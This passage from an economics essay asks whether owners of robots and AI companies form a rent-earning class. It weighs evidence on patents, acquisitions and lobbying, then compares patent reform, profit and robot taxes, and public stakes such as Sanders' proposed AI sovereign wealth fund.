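Ricardo divided society into landlords, capitalists and labourers, each with its own kind of income. By that standard, robot owners are a class if they live mainly from what they own, the same families stay in the group, and they share interests that conflict with everyone else's.

Large fortunes are growing faster than smaller ones. The top 1% held 32.5% of US household wealth, the highest share since records began in 1989 (Beren, 2026, *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*). The wealth of the top 0.1% more than doubled after 2019, while that of the rest of the top 1% grew by 68% (Osmonbekov, 2026, *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich*). A household with $200 million, roughly the average for the top 0.1%, would receive $10 million a year at a 5% return without working.

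Some of these fortunes are inherited. In 2025, the Swiss bank UBS counted 91 people worldwide who had become billionaires by inheritance in a year, with a combined total of about $298 billion, and 196 who had become billionaires through business, with about $387 billion.

Ordinary savers also find it hard to buy into private companies, as Trammell and Patel point out. US law generally limits private share sales to "accredited investors", who mostly qualify by earning more than $200,000 a year or owning more than $1 million besides their home. The Securities and Exchange Commission estimated that about 18% of households qualified in 2022, a much larger group than the top 1%. Large minimum investments and the need for personal connections narrow the group much further.

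A passage on the blog New Savanna (2026) puts the share of households that own AI companies, or the mostly private firms that finance them, at no more than 3%. That is too low if we count indirect owners, because Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet hold stakes in leading AI developers and anyone with an index fund owns a little of all three. The 3% figure may be about right if we count only people who own enough to live on.

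In *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (2026), Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve describes how AI could make such a group more exclusive. In one scenario, a few AI companies dominate because data, computing power and better models reinforce one another, and most of the returns go to their owners. In another, competition makes AI cheap and the gains spread widely. Barr does not predict which will happen.

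### The case against

Krugman rejects a two-class model of workers and capitalists as "much too simplistic", because neither group is uniform. But he makes a strong case that there is an oligarchy. Some owners are far richer than others, so income that moves from labour to capital goes disproportionately to a very small group, which can turn the money into political power.

Many rich people both own capital and work. *Homoploutia* (2020), by Yonatan Berman and Branko Milanovic, found that among the tenth of American adults with the most income from capital, the share who were also in the top tenth by income from work rose from about 17% in 1985 to 30% in 2018. This blurs Ricardo's distinction between capitalists and labourers, but it makes inequality worse because the same people receive both kinds of income.

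Business profits can also be pay for work. In *Capitalists in the Twenty-First Century* (2019), Matthew Smith, Danny Yagan and colleagues linked 11 million American firms to their owners' tax records and studied the profits of pass-through firms. When an owner retired or died early, the firm's profit fell by about three-quarters on average. Losing a passive investor should not have reduced profit, so Smith and colleagues treat three-quarters of this profit as a return on the owner's skills, contacts and effort. They conclude that most top earners live mainly from their own work.

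A profit that depends on the owner can still be a rent. Car dealerships are among the typical businesses in the study, and many US states bar carmakers from selling directly to the public. A dealer may work hard and also earn more because of those laws. The finding concerns regional firms with perhaps a hundred employees, so it applies much less to the shareholders of a company like Nvidia.

Employees who receive shares also complicate the idea of a separate owning class. Andrea Eisfeldt, Antonio Falato and Mindy Xiaolan call them "human capitalists" in a 2021 working paper of that name. They estimated that shares and options had come to make up almost 45% of the pay of highly skilled American workers. Counting this pay as labour income removed more than 60% of the fall in labour's share since the 1980s. An engineer at a robot company may therefore gain from automation as an owner. A warehouse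 worker whose job the robot takes over seldom has such shares, so there is still a division between owners and non-owners, but it now falls within the workforce.

The group's membership also changes. Steven Kaplan and Joshua Rauh found that 60% of the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans in 1982 had grown up wealthy, compared with 32% in 2011. People whose parents had some money made up most of the difference, rather than people who had grown up poor.

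Even the recent trend in incomes is mixed. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) found that the median family's income rose by 7% after inflation between the two surveys, while average income fell by 6% because richer families earned less. The 2022 survey asked about income in 2021, an unusually good year for selling shares, so part of the fall is probably temporary.

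### Do owners have a common interest?

Owners of different companies often want opposite things. If a warehouse company uses a robot that needs a patented gripper, the patent's owner wants a $40 royalty and the company's shareholders want to pay nothing. Robot owners could therefore be the strongest opponents of robot patent owners on the issue of patents.

The conflict is weaker if the same people own both companies through an index fund, because a royalty only moves money between companies they own. They lose the $40 if competition passes it to buyers, so they have a reason to prefer less competition in general.

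Researchers disagree about whether fund managers act on that reason. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu found in 2018 that US airline fares were 3% to 7% higher on the average route because the same investors owned shares in competing airlines. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone re-examined the airline data in 2022 and found no such effect. Neither study involves robots, and a shared interest in high profits would not by itself show that anyone had acted to obtain them.

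### Receiving a rent and seeking one

Suppose the inventor of the gripper sells the patent for $273 million, the value of its royalties at launch in the earlier example. The buyer receives the royalties but earns only 10% a year on the purchase price, which is an ordinary return. Any rent went to the inventor. The buyer didn't seek the rent but has a strong reason to defend it, because shortening the patent would cause a loss on the purchase. Tullock (1975) called this problem the transitional gains trap.

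Now suppose the patent on the gripper is about to expire, and its owner asks Congress for one more year. The extra year is worth about $40 million in royalties. If lobbying has a one in four chance of success, the owner can sensibly spend up to $10 million on it. This is rent-seeking in the strict sense, because the gripper already exists and didn't need the extra year to be invented.

Evidence of rent-seeking has to show that an owner spent money or effort to gain or protect income without improving a product or making it cheaper. Preferably, it should also show that the income would otherwise have been lower. A high profit margin is not enough evidence. A lawsuit is not enough either, because a company that sues over a valid patent may be protecting the return on real research.

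### Lobbying for longer or broader patents

In the 1980s and 1990s, a small group of large American companies campaigned for stronger patents worldwide. Susan Sell's book *Private Power, Public Law* (2003) describes how their Intellectual Property Committee, whose members included Pfizer, IBM, General Electric and General Motors, shaped the 1994 trade agreement known as TRIPS. The agreement requires member countries to protect patents for at least 20 years from filing.

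To comply, the United States replaced its patent term of 17 years from grant with one of 20 years from filing. A patent that took two years to grant now expired 20 years after filing instead of 19. Patents already in force in June 1995 received whichever term was longer, so the owners of many existing inventions, including robots, got extra time for work they had already done. However, the committee's main concern was copying abroad, and the longer term was probably a minor benefit to robot makers.

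Drug companies won a more valuable change in 1984, when Congress let them recover up to five years of patent life lost to testing and regulatory approval. Industrial robots need no such approval, so their makers cannot use this rule. The same law made generic drugs easier to sell, so it was a compromise between patent owners and generic drug makers.

Lobbying can also weaken patents. Large computing companies supported the America Invents Act of 2011, which created a cheaper way to challenge granted patents. These companies sell products that may infringe thousands of patents, so they often have more to lose than to gain from strong patents.

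James Bessen tried to measure the broader effect of politics on profits in *Accounting for Rising Corporate Profits* (2016). He compared the growth of US companies' profits and market values with their investment, research, lobbying and exposure to regulation. Investment and research explained much of the rise before 2000, while political activity and regulation explained a large part of it afterward. This is some of the best evidence that rent-seeking matters across the economy. But profitable companies can also afford more lobbyists, and the study does not separate out the effects of patents or robots.

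Robot companies have mostly asked governments for other things. In March 2025, their American trade association, the Association for Advancing Automation, brought members including Tesla and Boston Dynamics to Congress to call for a national robotics strategy. The association wanted tax incentives for buying robots, money for training and research, and a federal robotics office. Some of this, such as the research money, could also help others because research has spillovers, but a tax break for buying robots mainly benefits the companies that make and use them.

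Tariffs would be a more obvious source of rent, because they let domestic makers charge more without improving their products. In September 2025, the US Commerce Department began investigating whether imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security, a procedure that can lead to tariffs. But tariffs also raise the price of the foreign gears and motors that many American robot makers use, so even these companies may not want a tariff.

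### Buying rivals to remove them

A company that buys a rival's unfinished drug may profit more from stopping the work than from finishing it, because the new drug might mainly take sales from one the company already sells. *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), by Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma, compares acquired drug projects that overlapped with the buyer's own products to those that did not. The overlapping projects were about a quarter less likely to continue. The gap was largest where the buyer faced little competition or had a patent with many years to run.

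"Killer Acquisitions" estimates that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in its sample were made to shut down a competing project. Such deals were unusually common just below the size at which companies must notify competition regulators. Even a small share can matter if these deals remove the most promising competitors.

The closest case in robotics is Intuitive Surgical's merger with Computer Motion, after which Intuitive stopped selling Computer Motion's ZEUS surgical robot. But the merger also ended the patent lawsuits between the two companies, and a court might have forced one of the robots off the market anyway.

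Amazon's purchase of Kiva Systems deprived its competitors of a robot supplier. Kiva made robots that carry shelves to warehouse workers, and it sold them to several retailers. Amazon bought the company for $775 million in 2012 and then stopped selling the robots to others. It kept using the technology itself, and by 2025 it had more than a million robots of various kinds in use. Quiet Logistics, one of Kiva's customers, responded by developing its own robots, which led to the company Locus Robotics. If Amazon earned a rent from cutting off competitors, that rent attracted new suppliers within a few years.

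Google's robot purchases do not fit the pattern. Google closed Schaft, the Japanese maker of two-legged robots, in 2018, but it had no humanoid of its own to protect and seems to have lost interest.

Regulators sometimes stop a purchase before anyone can see its effects. In December 2021, the Federal Trade Commission sued to block Nvidia from buying Arm, whose chip designs Nvidia's competitors also use. The Commission argued that Nvidia could hold back designs or information from those competitors, including makers of chips for driver assistance. Nvidia dropped its plan to buy Arm two months later.

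### Patents that block competitors

Companies admit that they patent partly to block competitors. In 1994, Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh surveyed 1,478 research laboratories in US manufacturing. Among those that had patented products, 96% said that one reason was to prevent copying, 82% to block competitors from patenting related inventions, and only 28% to earn licence income. But blocking can be defensive. A robot maker may patent five versions of a gripper and use only one, so that nobody else can patent the other four and sue.

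*Patents to Products* (2020), a study of consumer goods by David Argente, Salomé Baslandze and colleagues, comes closer to showing the effect on competition. It compared the text of patents with descriptions of products in shops. The largest companies in a market patented more than smaller ones but introduced new products at a lower rate. After they patented, their sales were higher than their new products could explain, and competitors introduced fewer new products. We would expect this if market leaders use patents to keep others out, although a competitor might also give up because the leader's product is better.

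The evidence for robots consists of individual disputes. Luweimei's claim against Unitree is the clearest case of rent-seeking, but it failed. iRobot's settlement with Robotic FX removed a competitor, but that dispute was also about trade secrets. Disputes that reach court are also a poor sample, because the patents that block competitors most effectively may never lead to a lawsuit.

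## Which policies would change who receives the returns?

Each policy affects only some kinds of income. Shorter patents would not reduce profits from Nvidia's CUDA software or from customers who find it expensive to switch, and a tax on pure profit collects nothing from a firm that earns only an ordinary return. The table again uses the example of the patented gripper, which lets a robot do a $100 task for $60. Under a compulsory licence, the patent owner must let any company use the patent for a fee set by the government.

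| Policy | Price of a task | Owner keeps | Buyers save | Government receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $40 | $0 | $0 |
| Compulsory licence at $10 | $70 | $10 | $30 | $0 |
| 50% tax on the royalty | $100 | $20 | $0 | $20 |
| Robot tax of $10 a task | $100 | $30 | $0 | $10 |
| Patent expires | $60 | $0 | $40 | $0 |

The robot tax comes out of the royalty because no firm will pay more than $100 in total. If the robot had no patented parts, buyers would pay the tax as part of a $70 price.

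### Changing the patent

In the CEPR article, Baker writes that Congress can strengthen or weaken patent protection. The United States has strengthened it over four decades by lengthening terms and allowing patents on software and business methods. *Don't Fear the Robots* (Paul, 2018) recommends shorter terms as a first step towards sharing the gains from technology.

The gripper patent was worth $273 million at launch with 12 years of protection left, and would be worth about $195 million with seven. Buyers would get the $40 saving five years sooner, while the owner would lose only 29% of the patent's value, because income from later years is worth less at launch. If one such project in four succeeds, investors need $120 million from each success and would still go ahead with the shorter patent. If one in eight succeeds, they need $240 million, so they would go ahead with the longer patent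 but not the shorter one.

The evidence is mixed on how much invention weaker patents would prevent. Mariko Sakakibara and Lee Branstetter studied a 1988 reform that broadened Japanese patents and found hardly any extra research or invention at 307 firms. Josh Lerner examined 177 changes in patent law across 60 countries and 150 years, and found that inventors in countries that strengthened protection did not patent more afterward. Both results support Baker, though they mostly concern stronger patents rather than weaker ones. Research on cancer drugs by Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams supports the opposite view. They found that companies run far fewer trials where results take many years and so use up more of the patent's life, though impatient investors could also explain this. Robot makers probably resemble the Japanese firms more than the drug companies, since they rely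 heavily on secrecy and on being first to market.

In Korinek and Stiglitz's model, the best patent term is usually short enough to protect workers' living standards but long enough for some innovation to continue. A government could instead allow longer patents and compensate workers from a tax on capital, provided that the tax does not reduce investment much.

Another option is to narrow patents. A narrower gripper patent might let the $80 rival into the market and halve the royalty. The US Supreme Court restricted software patents in 2014, but in October 2025 the US patent office proposed rules that would protect patent holders by blocking many of the cheaper challenges to granted patents that Congress created in 2011.

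Two American cases suggest that compulsory licences can increase invention, a more encouraging result than their critics expect. Petra Moser and Alessandra Voena found that American invention rose by about 20% in the affected fields after the United States licensed German-owned chemical patents to American firms during the First World War. In 1956, an antitrust settlement made the telephone company Bell license its existing patents free of charge. Martin Watzinger and colleagues found that this increased invention for decades in other industries, but not in telecommunications, where Bell could still shut competitors out by other means.

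Critics object that inventors will do less research if they expect to lose control of the results. These two cases cannot show whether that is true, because the patents already existed and their owners had not expected the licences. The Bell case also suggests that a compulsory licence would do little to change Intuitive Surgical's position, because hospitals that use its robots cannot easily switch to another. In 2025, the European Union agreed on a rule for compulsory licences across its members, but the rule applies only in declared emergencies.

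Even abolishing patents would do little to change who receives the returns from most of today's robots, because the basic gear patents expired long ago. Patent reform would matter more for robotic hands.

### Paying inventors without a monopoly

A government can buy a patent and let everyone use the invention. France did this in 1839 with the daguerreotype, an early form of photography, by granting pensions to Louis Daguerre and to the son of his late partner. The right price is hard to set. Michael Kremer proposed in 1998 that companies bid for the patent at auction. The government would use the bids to estimate the patent's value, pay the inventor that amount plus a premium, and usually make the invention free for anyone to use. In a few cases chosen at random, the highest bidder would have to buy the patent, which would give companies a reason to bid what they thought it was worth.

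For the gripper, buyers would save $40 on each task, and firms would do tasks that the royalty had made too expensive. But taxpayers would pay the owner at least $273 million, including any rent. A buyout therefore ends the under-use of an invention without making its owner poorer. The owner could also bribe companies to bid high, since they would seldom have to pay what they bid.

Baker prefers that the government pay for research directly and leave the results open. In the gripper example, taxpayers would spend $120 million per success, and no one would collect a royalty. Korinek and Stiglitz agree that this would be best if officials could choose and supervise projects perfectly, but they think private companies are often better at producing inventions. The path-finding and mapping methods described earlier show that open public research can work in robotics. They are weaker evidence that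 it can turn a prototype into a reliable product, which took Unimation many years of private funding.

### Taxing pure profit

A firm that saves $40 by using a robot still gains $20 if a tax on pure profit takes half, so it still uses the robot. A firm whose robot earns only the ordinary return has no pure profit and owes nothing, so the tax doesn't change its decision either.

The practical version is a cash-flow tax, which *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) describes as a tax with an immediate deduction for all investment and no deduction for interest. Suppose a machine costs $100 and lasts a year, investors want a 10% return, and the tax rate is 50%.

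| | Machine that brings in $110 | Machine that brings in $150 |
|---|---|---|
| Tax saved when the firm buys it | $50 | $50 |
| Owner's own outlay | $50 | $50 |
| Tax a year later | $55 | $75 |
| Owner receives | $55 | $75 |
| Owner's return | 10% | 50% |

The government in effect pays half the cost of each machine and takes half the receipts. On the first machine it earns only the 10% that any investor would want, and on the second it collects half the pure profit. An ordinary income tax of 50% would take $5 of the first machine's $10 gain, so its owner would earn only 5% and would not have bought it.

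A cash-flow tax works only if the government shares losses too. Suppose investors fund eight gripper projects at $30 million each and one succeeds. Before tax, they spend $240 million to earn $273 million. Under a 50% tax with refunds for the failures, they spend $120 million and keep $136.5 million, so the research is still profitable. Without refunds, they would spend $225 million to keep the same $136.5 million, so they wouldn't invest. In 2025 the US Commerce Department discussed a cruder tax, a charge of 1% to 5% of each patent's value, according to the Wall Street Journal. Such a charge would take some of the ordinary return on research along with the rent.

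Norway already taxes oil production in roughly this way. Since 2022 its special oil tax has let companies deduct investment immediately and has refunded the tax value of their losses. Together with the normal company tax, it takes 78% of the profit, and companies continue to invest. But a company can move patents abroad, unlike oil fields, by selling them to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and paying it royalties. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) cites this kind of profit shifting as a central weakness of corporate taxes. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum corporate tax rate of 15%, but a deal in January 2026 exempted American multinationals from the agreement's main rules.

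Korinek and Stiglitz argue that a government could use such taxes to compensate the losers from automation without distorting the economy. In their model, one more machine lowers the wages of existing workers and raises the income of existing capital by the same amount. The owners had already invested and did nothing to earn this windfall, so taxing it does not change what they do.

In the earlier example, a firm saves $40 and the displaced worker loses $26, so a tax of $26 could compensate the worker and leave the firm $14 ahead. But if the robot costs $80, the firm gains only $20, and even taxing away the whole gain would not cover the worker's $26 loss. Korinek and Stiglitz accept that compensation can fail when markets are imperfect, as they are when jobs pay rents. They also acknowledge that tax officials would find it hard to separate old capital from new, and that rich innovators may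 lobby against redistribution.

A profit tax's neutrality is a drawback if the aim is to slow automation. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes a model in which firms automate too much. A proportional tax on profits doesn't change this, because the level of automation that earns the most before tax also earns the most after it. A tax on each automated task does affect how much firms automate, because it makes automating each task less profitable.

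### Taxing robots

A $10 tax on each robot task would stop a firm from using a robot that does the task for $95, but not one that does it for $60. The tax therefore falls on the ordinary return as well as on rents, and it discourages the machines that save least. This is harmful if the $95 robot is a small but real improvement, but useful if the worker's pay includes a rent. A $26 tax, equal to what the worker loses, would keep the wasteful $80 robot from replacing hand work while still allowing the $60 robot to do so.

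Many economists think the United States should begin by removing the tax advantage that machines have over workers. *Automation and Taxation* (2021) summarises the argument that US taxes favour capital and so encourage firms to automate jobs for little gain. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the effective tax rate on labour was more than 25%, against about 5% on equipment and software after a tax cut in 2017.

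The tax law of July 2025 went further and made the immediate deduction for equipment permanent, and companies can still deduct much of their interest. Suppose a company borrows $100 at 10% to buy a machine that brings in $110 a year later. At the 21% corporate rate, the deduction saves the company $21 in tax at once, and it pays $21 in tax a year later, after subtracting its interest. In effect, the government has lent the company $21 for a year without interest, which is a small subsidy for buying the machine.

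Studies of the best tax system favour a robot tax only under particular conditions. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022), in *Should Robots be Taxed?*, find that a government should tax robots while today's routine workers, who can no longer change occupation, are still working. Once they retire, the best rate is zero, because younger people can choose other careers. Guerreiro and colleagues also find that a well-designed income tax would reduce inequality at a lower cost to the economy.

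Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning reach a similar answer with a different method in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023). They use estimates of how robots affect wages at different pay levels to calculate a best tax of between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value. They add that the best rate may fall as automation spreads, even if inequality grows. There would be little reason to tax robots if the government could identify displaced workers and pay them directly, but both studies assume it cannot.

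A robot tax would also be hard to administer. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports doubts about whether a tax office could define a robot. A definition based on replacing labour would also cover washing machines and spreadsheets. South Korea avoided the problem in 2017 by reducing a tax break for automation equipment, a change newspapers called the first robot tax. Korinek and Lockwood would tax what consumers pay for robot services, such as home cleaning, but not the machines that businesses use.

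### Sharing ownership

Even without rents, robot owners earn an ordinary return on their capital, and spreading that return means spreading ownership. At a 5% return, a worker needs $1 million of capital to replace a $50,000 wage.

Freeman would start by giving employees shares in their own firms and bonuses tied to profits. If a robot raises a firm's profit, the firm's workers then receive some of the gain. A 2016 review by Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues, covering 102 samples of firms, found that firms with employee ownership performed slightly better, so the policy need not make firms much less efficient. But employees whose savings are in their employer's shares can lose their jobs and savings at once, and workers displaced at a firm that fails to automate get nothing from the firm that succeeds. Because of the second problem, Freeman also wants pension funds, mutual funds and public wealth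 funds to hold shares for everyone.

Alaska and Norway are the usual models for a public fund. Alaska must save at least a quarter of its mineral royalties, and since 1982 it has paid residents a yearly dividend, which was $1,000 in 2025. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the payments did not reduce overall employment, although more people worked part time. Norway's fund is worth about $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 per Norwegian. The government may spend about 3% of the fund each year, which is its expected return, and this money goes into the national budget instead of dividends. Politics can weaken either arrangement. Since 2016, Alaska's politicians have used part of the money for ordinary government spending and paid smaller dividends than the original formula would give.

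Both funds began with oil that the public already owned. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, objects that AI companies are a very different source of wealth. A government that wants shares in them has to buy, bargain for or take those shares. If it buys at the market price, the price already includes the rents that investors expect, so the fund earns an ordinary return, like the buyer of the gripper patent. The fund would share in future profits, but today's owners would keep the rents they have already gained.

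### Taxing capital that can move

A 2% tax on wealth takes two-fifths of a 5% return, even if none of that return is a rent. Korinek and Lockwood therefore prefer to tax consumption while people still do most of the spending. A constant consumption tax takes part of people's existing wealth when they spend it, but leaves the reward for saving another dollar unchanged. They would tax ordinary returns only if governments could not raise consumption taxes far enough.

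Trammell and Patel accept that capital taxes reduce saving, and expect this to damage growth more in a fully automated economy than it does today. They still favour a steeply progressive tax on capital, because a consumption tax would leave ownership, and the power that comes with it, concentrated among a few people. They would tax large inheritances most. About half of what people leave is money they had saved in case they lived longer, so taxing it discourages saving less. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, also favour capital taxes, to fund a basic income or a grant of capital to everyone, if machines come to do nearly all work.

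The main obstacle to taxing capital is that it can move to another country. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts in two countries, one of which raises its tax. The investor leaves existing factories in place but puts all new money into the country with the lower tax. At a 5% return, the low-tax country has twice as much capital as the other after around a decade. At a 100% return, which they think full automation might allow, this takes a year. Robots would also need no local workforce, so they could go almost anywhere. Land and minerals cannot move, but they earn only about 5% of world income, which limits how much a tax on them can raise.

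Trammell and Patel propose an international agreement as the remedy, but they are not confident of getting one. Individual countries have made little progress on their own. France's National Assembly voted in February 2025 for a minimum tax of 2% on fortunes above €100 million, but the Senate rejected it, and the Assembly itself rejected it that October. A month later, 78% of Swiss voters rejected a 50% tax on inheritances above 50 million francs.

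### Public stakes in AI companies

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders published the text of a bill that would place a one-time tax of 50% on leading AI companies, payable in shares (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* reports that the tax would also cover advanced robotics companies with receipts above $200 million. A public fund would hold the shares and pay out 5% of its value each year, partly as cash and partly through services such as health care and housing, according to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. Sanders expects the fund to be worth $7 trillion, according to The Center Square. The yearly payout would then be $350 billion, or about $1,000 per American.

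A surprise tax on existing shares cannot discourage investment that has already happened, and it would capture half of the rents that investors expect. But Korinek and Lockwood warn that owners may see it as expropriation and fear another. Investors in a young robot company would also know that it must give up half its shares once its receipts pass $200 million, although the government would not have shared the cost of the companies that failed. They would face the same problem as the gripper investors under a profit tax without refunds.

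The bill would give the fund votes and board seats as well as shares, and the companies might challenge it as unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms*. The bill had not become law when the report appeared in August 2026.

President Trump has discussed voluntary stakes instead. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. That is a single payment of about $175 per American, or about $9 a year at a 5% payout. Officials considered putting AI shares into a public fund or into "Trump Accounts", according to a Semafor report relayed in eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*. The 2025 tax law created these accounts and gives each American child born between 2025 and 2028 $1,000 to invest in US shares.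 At 5% a year, that grows to about $2,400 by age 18. IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026) reports that no details of the talks on AI stakes were public as of July.

Either plan would make the government a part-owner of companies it also regulates. American Action Forum fears that the government would protect these companies from new competitors, which could preserve the rents the public was meant to share. Ma (2026), in *AI needs its own sovereign fund*, replies that a well-designed fund can keep ownership separate from regulation. Ma also wants the fund to reinvest part of its income rather than pay it all out.

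Anthropic and OpenAI have both published policy papers that support sharing the gains widely and discuss options such as public funds and tax reform, but the papers don't commit the companies to anything. OpenAI made a more binding arrangement in October 2025, when it restructured and its non-profit foundation received about 26% of the company. The foundation's board will choose which causes receive its share of any future rent, so the public has no direct claim on that money.
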